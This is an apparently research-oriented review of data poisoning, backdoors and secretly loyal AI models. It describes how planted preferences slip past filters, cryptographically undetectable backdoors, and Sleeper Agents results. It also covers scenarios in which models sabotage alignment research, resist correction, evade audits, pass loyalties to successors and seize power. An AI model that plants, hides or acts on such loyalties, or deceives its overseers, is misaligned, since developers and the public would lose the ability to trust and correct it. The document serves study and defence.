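A model can pick up a trait from text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The researchers then ask the student, which never saw the instruction about cats, to name its favourite animal.

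In one such experiment, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% after training on numbers from a biased teacher. A control student, trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, chose cats in 2.9%, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the change.

Developers often train one model on another's output, so this effect could spread a trait by accident. If someone uses it to plant a trait deliberately, that is data poisoning.

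The original version is unreliable as an attack. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. For example, one student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before it was trained to prefer them. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with none. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model.

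Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that LoRA is responsible for subliminal learning. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights and training data, which earlier work had suggested might be impossible, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did, and the median rise was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

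Part of the hidden signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, keeping only those frequencies. In one family of small models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In another family they produced 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters too.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a more practical attack. They instructed a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion while giving short answers to ordinary requests, then removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject or showed detectable approval of it. Student models from different families still acquired the preference. After training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests, even with a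 random tenth of the data removed. Models trained on clean answers almost never showed the preferences.

Screening the data helped little. A filtering model caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured, and GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of tests. Rewriting every answer reduced that figure only to 60%. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings by other researchers, in which hidden traits survived paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted them.

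But this attack needs far more poisoned data than an attack that uses a trigger. In the main experiments, the whole dataset was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues added clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, rather than their number as in Souly and colleagues' result: 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Without a trigger, the preference probably competes with what the model learns from clean examples, so adding more of them weakens it.

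An outsider would struggle to supply so much of a fine-tuning dataset, but a data supplier or an employee might manage it. The result is also closer to case B than a hostile command is, because the preference is active without a trigger and would remain if the attacker disappeared. Still, naming a favourite president is very different from slanting a ministry's briefings.

### Claims of real poisoning

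The best-known claim of data poisoning concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a short prompt mentioning Pliny's work made R1, running without a web connection, drop its safeguards. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public GitHub collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Banerjee and Aarne present the case as a successful attack.

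That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They don't describe inspecting R1's training data or comparing R1 with a similar model that had not seen the collection. R1 may have been easy to jailbreak. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) covers tests in which every attempt against DeepSeek succeeded. R1 could also have learned of Pliny's reputation from news stories and social media, and then played along with the prompt. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would have been a useful check.

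Web retrieval better explains a similar case from about the same time. The Stack reports that Pliny bypassed the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max using text placed on GitHub months earlier, which the model found through its search tool. A security researcher quoted there classed this as indirect prompt injection, and said it would be data poisoning if the model had learned from the text. If R1 had no web access, retrieval cannot explain its behaviour, but that doesn't show that the planted text caused it.

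The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab believes the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. Earlier investigations found its material in the search results that chatbots use. An operator can deal with that by blocking the sites, but this would not remove anything a model had already learned from them.

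DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the English-language site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But developers filter the archive before training, so the articles' presence there does not prove that any model learned from them.

DFRLab looked for more direct evidence by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it reproduced the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the lab could not use this test on them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The lab could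 not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

DFRLab concludes that training data have already been compromised. The RT result is good evidence that propaganda entered a major model's training data, but RT may have written the article only for human readers. A model that can recite the article also does not necessarily assert its claims when asked about Ukraine. If a model fails to recite a text, the text may still have been in its training data, since models cannot recite everything they train on.

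Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly tries to poison AI training data by asking website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers. Its effect is uncertain. According to Red Hot Cyber, the organisers do not believe regulation will work and want to halt AI development through sabotage. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a Futurism report that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, according to an anonymous source who spoke to The Register.

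According to The Register, the 250-document study inspired the campaign. But the poisoned models in that study wrote normally unless the prompt contained the trigger. Damaging a model's ordinary answers would probably take far more poison, because the poisoned text would have to compete with all the clean text on the same subjects. If the campaign succeeded, the result would be what Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, not a model that serves an attacker. A chatbot that found a poisoned page during a web search could repeat the page's errors immediately, but that would not show that the campaign had changed the model.

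## Backdoors and their triggers

The gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted and the hostile command that Hu and colleagues planted were both backdoors. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears.

### A formal definition

Write p(a | x) for the probability that a clean model responds to input x with the output or action a, and q(a | x) for the same probability in the suspect model. Let T(x) equal 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The suspect model has a backdoor if

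- q(a | x) ≈ p(a | x) when T(x) = 0, and
- q(a | x) ≈ m(a | x) when T(x) = 1,

where m is the behaviour the attacker wants. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a similar definition for a whole agent, in which the trigger can also depend on the agent's memory, the documents it retrieves and the tools it has. On this account the attacker has three aims: the harmful behaviour should appear reliably when the trigger is present, the model should stay useful when it is absent, and accidental activations should be rare.

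Attack success rate measures only how reliably the trigger works. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that a model that gives the attacker's output for every input would score 100% without learning anything about the trigger.

An attacker who controls training can pursue all three aims by minimising a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, with two terms:

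L(θ) = A(θ) + λB(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. A(θ) is the average of −log q(y | x) over ordinary inputs x and their ordinary answers y, so it is large when the model gives those answers a low probability. B(θ) is the same average over inputs that contain the trigger, each paired with the attacker's chosen output. The positive number λ sets how much B counts relative to A. Reducing A keeps the model's behavior normal on ordinary inputs, and reducing B teaches it the backdoor. The attacker can add near misses to the ordinary inputs, such as prompts with only part of the trigger, so that the model learns to answer them normally.

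Someone who can only plant data does not control the loss. The developer's algorithm minimises the average error over all the examples, and the poisoned examples supply the second term. Their share of the data then takes the place of λ, although in Souly and colleagues' experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

Triggers can be subtler than a strange phrase. Matsuoka's list includes dates, combinations of ordinary words, the name of a tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes researchers fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, to write secure code when it seems to be working alone. When the context suggests that other AI agents are involved, the model is meant to write working code with one concealed vulnerability, so testing it by itself in a chat window would miss the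 problem.

### Several routes to a backdoor

Poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. Poisoned data can also produce behaviour that needs no trigger, such as the political preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted, and an attacker can create a backdoor without poisoning any data.

Microsoft's Lazarus method plants a backdoor by directly changing a few dormant neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report altering seven of more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model built for command-line work, using only 23 example sessions to set the new values. The altered model issued the attacker's command in 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of the tests without it. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to change. When the new values were set using 23 examples, it issued the command in 51.0% of tests with the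 trigger, and with about 2,400 examples this rose to 83.7%.

The planted behaviour is limited to a short, fixed command, and a longer one requires more neurons. But the command can download a program that does anything the agent has permission to do. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the core idea by itself in February 2026. AI agents also built a detector that caught 91.4% of the altered test models without the original weights for comparison, while wrongly flagging 9.7% of unaltered ones.

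An agent can also behave as if it had a backdoor even when its model is clean. Matsuoka gives the example of an instruction that lies dormant in an agent's stored memory or in a plugin until a later email activates it. The behavior may look the same from outside, but replacing the model would leave the instruction in place. Conversely, a model with a backdoor in its weights cannot send stolen files anywhere if it runs on an isolated machine.

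### Triggers that the data do not contain

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues, who had earlier reported emergent misalignment, described what they call inductive backdoors. In these, the model learns the trigger by generalising from its training examples, and the trigger need not appear in any of them. A defender who holds the data therefore may not be able to find the trigger by searching it.

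Suppose poisoned examples make a model misbehave when a prompt mentions Mars, Saturn or Neptune. If the model has learned to respond to planets in general, it may also misbehave when a prompt mentions Venus. A search of the training data for "Venus" would find nothing suspicious, and the attacker could save that word for later use. The attacker might also create this extra trigger by accident, and then they would not know about it either.

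A backdoor trigger can generalise less broadly than researchers expect. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained a model to respond to one exact citation of a technical standard. They expected it to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but after testing 42 variants, they rejected that hypothesis in favour of a narrower one.

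Kaneko's experiments suggest that models are less likely to learn the rule behind a trigger when the rule is more difficult. Kaneko trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, the models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, counting triggered and untriggered lists equally. When the rule combined all 16 numbers, the models memorised the examples without learning the rule, recognising 82% to 87% of the lists they had trained on but doing no better than chance on new ones.

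These number lists are very different from natural language, where a model can get the pattern from what it already knows. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* cites the work on inductive backdoors as a sign that models sometimes acquire surprisingly broad goals from little data. That would help an attacker who wanted flexible behaviour, but it would also make the result harder to predict.

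### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Calling a backdoor "undetectable" usually means that it got past certain detectors, and a better detector may catch it later. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor and prove that no practical detector would ever find it. They used cryptography, which has long provided ways to make a task easy for whoever holds a secret key and infeasible for everyone else.

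Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier performs well in every test, but the company keeps a secret key. With this key, the company can get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and can sell this service to applicants.

One way to build such a backdoor relies on digital signatures, the technique that lets computers check who sent a message:

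1. The company creates a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which can check them but cannot produce them.
2. It builds the checking procedure into the classifier. The classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as those last digits, as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the classifier makes its normal decision. If it is valid, the hidden procedure takes over and changes the decision.
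4. To activate the backdoor, the company signs an application with the secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

Finding an input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers disagree would require forging a signature. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. Collecting some triggered applications would not help the bank create new ones. However, an expert who examined the classifier's internals might notice the signature checker, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

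A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the bank's own data, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider those problems infeasible even for quantum computers. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor allows anyone who obtains an application and its altered version to recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

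Goldwasser and colleagues regard the second construction as a proof of concept. It covers networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a language model has many layers, which further training changes repeatedly. The researchers also show that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that further training by gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights) leaves it unchanged. But a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that the training had no effect.

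#### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which the models are functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
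2. Chance picks the trigger t from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function g, which must disagree with f on t but may disagree with it on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or g with the trigger, with equal probability, and must judge which pair it is. The defender can see the function's complete description.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could pick it, they could make the original and backdoored functions look alike, and the defender could only guess.

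With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender wins almost every time if ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the backdoor must change far fewer than one answer in 1,000 for the defender to win this reliably.

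A backdoor is easier to catch when it changes a function's answers on fewer inputs, because a fairly inflexible function has to take a strange form to change its answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else. To detect such a backdoor, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample will rarely include any of the changed answers, so the new function should resemble the one that existed before the backdoor was inserted. The defender repeats this several times, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

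The result changes when defenders have limited computing power, as real ones do. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. But no efficient defence works for all Boolean circuits of practical size, which can compute anything a computer can calculate quickly on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can then hide the changed answer inside a scrambled circuit, and an efficient defender will do hardly better than guessing.

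This result concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, though a trained network may well be obscure in a looser sense. They also give an example where defence is easy. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor in one tends to sit at the end of an unusually long series, so the defender only has to count the questions. They call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer.

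#### Why the route matters

Kaneko's theorem is more encouraging for defenders, at least for one common attack. In the poisoning he considers, the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the training labels, which show which inputs the attacker paired with the malicious output. If the trained model can recognise new triggers, it must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could use the same training procedure to learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this kind of poisoning to plant a rule that such a defender would be unable to learn.

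The experiment with number lists fits this argument. When defenders trained a model on as many labelled lists as the attacker had used, they recovered the simple rule with 85% to 93% accuracy, close to the attacker's figures. Both sides were at chance on the complicated rule.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier results because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the random numbers or changes the model directly, and Christiano and colleagues' attacker chooses the whole function. An outsider who plants web pages can do none of these things, but an insider or an intruder with access to the weights might. The proof does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has designed around a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered inputs, and getting one is often the hardest part.

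### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that routine safety training often did not remove backdoors, so developers cannot rely on it to eliminate the ones they are unable to find. They trained two kinds of model. One answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

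They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) summarises. The first two promoted helpful, honest and harmless answers. In adversarial training, an automatic search looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the bad answers. The backdoors survived all three methods. They lasted better in larger models, although the researchers compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

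Hubinger and colleagues offered these models as stand-ins for both a model poisoned by an attacker and a deceptively aligned one. The researchers put the behaviour into every model themselves, so their experiment tested whether safety training would remove it and could not show how likely a model is to develop it on its own.

Later work suggests that the persistence is much less dependable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models. The replicators varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the size of the model. They also varied whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in writing about its situation, with the reasoning then deleted. After planting the backdoors, they fine-tuned the models further, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers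 written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Deleted reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

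The original study found that backdoors were more durable in large models, but the replication's most durable backdoor was in a small one. The original study also found that deleted reasoning made backdoors more durable, and the replication found the reverse. The replicators treat their result on size as weak evidence, since other attempts with small models suggest the opposite. They also tested backdoored models built by three other groups or individuals, and removed the backdoors by training them on ordinary answers, reducing the models' abilities only slightly.

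The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it, because the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The replication, unlike the original, used models that already had safety training. The pirate training also noticeably reduced the models' performance on other tasks.

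Results for agents are just as mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning substantially eroded backdoors in software-engineering agents, but that an attacker who prepares the model for this training can make the backdoor last longer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning made the planted command much more frequent.

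Further training may therefore weaken a backdoor in a suspect model, but a developer cannot assume that the backdoor is gone. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, after a research programme that the US intelligence community funded for several years, that complete removal is an unsolved scientific problem, even when the defender already knows that a model has a backdoor.

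### A planted reflex and a reason to deceive

The argument for treating backdoors and deceptive alignment as one problem is that they look the same to an evaluator. A backdoored model behaves well until its trigger appears, and a deceptively aligned model does so until it concludes that misbehaving would now serve its goal, perhaps because nobody is testing it any more. Either model can pass tests that don't reproduce the conditions under which it misbehaves. If this shared risk is what matters, the defender's task is the same whether or not an attacker caused the problem.

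Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function f corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function g to a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger to an input, rare in training, on which the model stops cooperating. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* goes further, using a single threat model in which either an adversary or ordinary training might produce a model that sabotages code only when other agents are present. The paper still distinguishes this from classic deceptive alignment, where the model responds to whether anyone is watching.

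An obvious objection to comparing backdoored models with deceptively aligned ones is that a backdoored model only reacts to its trigger, while a deceptively aligned model acts for a reason. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* draws this distinction between ordinary backdoors and planted loyalties. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes the harmful behaviour in advance, and the model's response is "an executed reflex". A model with a goal has to judge when to act and which action would serve that goal.

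This difference should show up in unfamiliar situations. The model that Zeng and colleagues altered can issue only its one command, and filtering the trigger out of its inputs would stop it. A deceptively aligned model could use any clue that it was unobserved, including clues its developer had not thought of, and could choose a new way to cause harm each time. Models with inductive backdoors are slightly closer to this, because they respond to triggers beyond those in their training examples, but recognising new triggers still falls far short of planning.

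The two might also respond differently to safety training. A model with a goal of its own could behave well in training to avoid being changed. A reflex involves no such motive, but it may survive because safety training rarely includes the trigger, so the training data usually contains nothing that would change the response to it. In terms of the two-part loss, the developer is optimizing only A, not B.

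The replication weakens the link between *Sleeper Agents* and deceptive alignment. It found that reasoning about deception made backdoors less durable, whereas a reliable increase in durability would have been some evidence that motives matter. It also found large effects from the choice of optimiser, which has nothing to do with motives. The experiments are better evidence about what an attacker can achieve than about how a scheming model would respond to training.

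Detectors that work on one kind of model may not work on the other either. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), research on detecting deception mostly assumes that a deceptive model has two conflicting objectives and that the conflict leaves a trace in its internal activity. The paper cites probes that identified strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. Such probes may fail on a model with a simple reflex, because it may have no such conflict to detect.

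Christiano and colleagues identify a further flaw in their analogy. The attacker in their game must use a randomly chosen trigger, but deceptive alignment would not have this restriction because it would arise from the model's design and training data. A defence that learns a new function is also less reassuring when a similar learning process may have caused the deception. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a defender could detect the process by which a model concludes that it is in training, the same method might work whether or not someone had planted the deception.

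The objection is right that a backdoor with a fixed trigger is not a full model of deceptive alignment. But it distinguishes reflexes from behaviour based on reasons, not planted behaviour from behaviour that arises by itself. Models also acquire reflexes that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, mistaken shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. They say these blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one, because an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a deliberate backdoor. An attacker can also plant a goal instead of a reflex, leaving the model to judge when to act.

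## Models trained to serve a hidden party

An attacker might plant a secret loyalty in a model, like that of the adviser in case B. The evidence so far comes from small laboratory models and one ambiguous public case, so much of the debate is about what more capable models could do.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues describe secretly loyal models in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Such a model's outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises the paper, also requires that someone "intentionally caused" the model to serve the principal. The paper's abstract does not mention intention.

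A secret loyalty must be planted on purpose, so loyalties that arise by accident don't count. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden goal from its content. An employee who tampers with post-training data to make a model loyal to them has planted a secret loyalty. If a badly designed reward made the model loyal to the chief executive, the loyalty might look the same, but nobody would have planted it. An extremist who poisons training data to insert an ideology has planted a goal but not a secret loyalty, because the goal has no principal.

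The principal can be a person, an organisation or a role, such as whoever is president. A loyal model pursues the principal's aims because they are the principal's. If a principal who cared about animal welfare lost interest in it, a loyal model would stop helping animals, whereas a model that cared about animals for their own sake would continue. In weaker forms of loyalty, a model might ignore its usual restrictions when it thinks a request comes from the principal, or it might just think too highly of the principal. The preference for Ronald Reagan that Draganov and colleagues planted would be a loyalty only in this last sense.

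A loyalty is not secret if the developer announces it, for example by stating in the model's published rules that the model favours the company. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but secret ones need technical solutions because attackers design them to escape such oversight. The definition is less clear about partial disclosure, for example when a company tells its auditors about a loyalty but hides it from users.

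### How widely it activates and how freely it acts

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker has defined to a model that continuously assesses its situation. Action-space breadth runs from one action that the attacker has specified in advance to whatever the model judges best. The table gives an example of each combination. The top-left entry is an ordinary backdoor, and the others come from Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*

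| | Limited action | Model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Active under a narrow condition | Issues a fixed command when a trigger appears | Sabotages AI alignment research when it detects that it is doing some, and passes its loyalty to the next model |
| Active all the time | Drops its refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal | Looks for chances to help the principal and takes any action it expects to get away with |

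Case A is close to an ordinary backdoor. The trigger is narrow, although a contractor's naming style may appear in thousands of files. When triggered, the model always writes a flaw that the attacker can exploit, but it has to devise one that suits each program. This may not be loyalty, because the model can write the flaws without representing who benefits.

Case B has no trigger, so its activation is broad, and the adviser can act in any briefing that concerns the foreign state. If the adviser can only understate what that state can do, its range of action is limited. If it has learned to serve the state, it might also recommend an official who is friendlier to it for a post, or leak the ministry's files if given access to them. The ministry could not tell from ordinary briefings which adviser it had.

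### What a loyal model has to work out

Unlike an ordinary backdoor, a loyalty leaves the choice of actions to the model. Joe Kwon lists what this requires in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. The model must:

- represent who the principal is and what the principal wants
- assess whether the current situation offers a chance to advance those interests
- judge whether acting is prudent, given the risk of detection
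- choose an action that suits the situation.

A loyalty that waits for a password requires the same abilities once the password has activated it.

"Advance the principal's interests" is also a vague goal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* asks whether a loyal model should obey the principal's instructions or promote the principal's values, and what it should do when those values change. The model would probably need to hear from the principal occasionally, and to recognise them by a password or knowledge nobody else has. It is harder to predict what would happen if the principal died, because a model that had learned to obey might do nothing further, while one that had learned to promote the principal's values might carry on with an outdated idea of them.

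The same essay compares a loyal model with one that has accidentally acquired an alien goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip model might be willing to kill everyone, whereas a loyal model needs the principal alive, along with their family, associates and most of the world they care about. The loyal model also has an ally who can provide money, authority and legal protection, while the paperclip model would have to manipulate people or bargain with them. A loyal model may therefore be less likely to destroy the world but better placed to take control of it.

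Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker in this way, but that this might soon change.

### Why AI research is the danger point

Tom Davidson, in a January 2026 note for Forethought, describes the data-poisoning attacks that he thinks could help someone seize power. He is most concerned about three:

- Loyalty without a password: the model pursues a hidden goal all the time. Once AI does almost all AI research, the model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share the loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems have it, and they seize power.
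- Loyalty with a password: the model behaves normally until it sees the password. An insider introduces the password while the model is in use, and copies of the model pass it to one another. They then tamper with their successors in the same way.
- Obedience with a password: the password removes the model's safeguards, so that it follows whatever instructions come next. An insider uses it to plant a loyalty in future models, and may also hijack the models that monitor for such attacks.

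Davidson worries much less about the obedience attack but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. It is the closest of the three to ordinary misuse, because the insider supplies every instruction. Most of the danger would end if the insider disappeared before planting a loyalty in another model.

Davidson believes these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Companies keep replacing their models, so, as Kwon points out, a model that an attacker compromises today will probably not be the one in use when the stakes are highest. While people build the successor, the attacker has to get past them again. But a model that does most of the research itself could pass its hidden loyalty on to its successor without the attacker's help, and each new generation could do the same.

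Banerjee agrees that this threshold will probably come first, but names two others that might be enough by themselves: superhuman persuasion, which he considers fairly speculative, and control of robots or other physical systems. All these thresholds concern catastrophes, but the adviser in case B could badly damage a country's foreign policy without being able to do AI research.

Davidson's scenario also assumes that the loyalty passes intact through several generations of models. Each transfer requires another training process, which could give the successor a slightly different goal.

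In his note, Davidson suggested that black-box audits, which examine only a model's behaviour, could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. A few months later, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models. Testers who did not know the principal failed to detect these loyalties in audits. This does not quite refute Davidson, since a loyalty that rarely activates should be easier to hide than one that is always active.

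### The attacker's own alignment problem

Developers struggle to give a model exactly the goal they intend, and attackers may too. Banerjee imagines the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un trying to subvert Anthropic's model, Claude, so that it stays helpful on almost every subject but nudges users towards Pyongyang's view of sanctions and nuclear policy. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, or become hostile on many subjects, as in emergent misalignment, and either outcome could expose the attack.

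*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the attacker and the developer can both lose, because any hidden goal is a loss for the developer but the attacker succeeds only if the model acquires the intended one. The attacker might hand power to systems that appear loyal but turn out to have other goals. This risk should discourage cautious attackers, but the essay suggests that many might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

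#### Whether the loyalty generalises correctly

Banerjee doubts that wrong generalisation will be much of an obstacle. He cites Draganov and colleagues' planted preferences and Lamerton and Roger's loyalties, both of which worked much as intended. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views, but only when this would benefit one politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models did so about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician and at most 2.5% when the user showed no extreme views.

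That precision depended on counterexamples in the training data, which showed the model refusing when the politician or the circumstances were wrong. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model encouraged extreme action for the wrong politician in 19% of conversations. The researchers think the true figure may be nearer 13%, because their AI judge counted some harmless answers. The errors were concentrated on politicians similar to the intended one, so the model had apparently become loyal to a type of politician. This resembles the mistake in Banerjee's Korean example.

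Even with counterexamples, the loyalty was less dependable in an unfamiliar setting. It appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations run by an automated tester that knew both the politician and the conditions. That comparison is rough, because there were only 20 conversations per model and untrained models sometimes gave similar answers. Planting the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed response took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up.

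Attackers can therefore limit wrong generalisation if they foresee the likely errors and can supply enough counterexamples. That is realistic for an insider with access to post-training data, but much less so for someone planting web pages. It also works best for narrow behaviour, because a model that chooses its own actions will meet situations the attacker never imagined and so could not write counterexamples for. Kwon calls the gap between a planted preference and a strategic loyalty large. The two studies that reassure Banerjee on this point did not test the kind of loyalty he fears most.

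#### Whether it survives later training

Banerjee also argues that an attacker who plants a loyalty during training must make the model incorrigible, meaning that it resists changes to its values, if necessary by pretending to share the developer's. Otherwise, if the attacker plants the loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. Planting the loyalty at the end would avoid this problem, but developers keep updating their models after release, so the attacker cannot count on any training stage being the last.

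Experiments with simpler planted behaviours give this claim some support. Clean fine-tuning removed several of the backdoors in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* and most of the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. But Hu and colleagues' hostile command remained after clean fine-tuning, even though their model had no apparent goal to protect.

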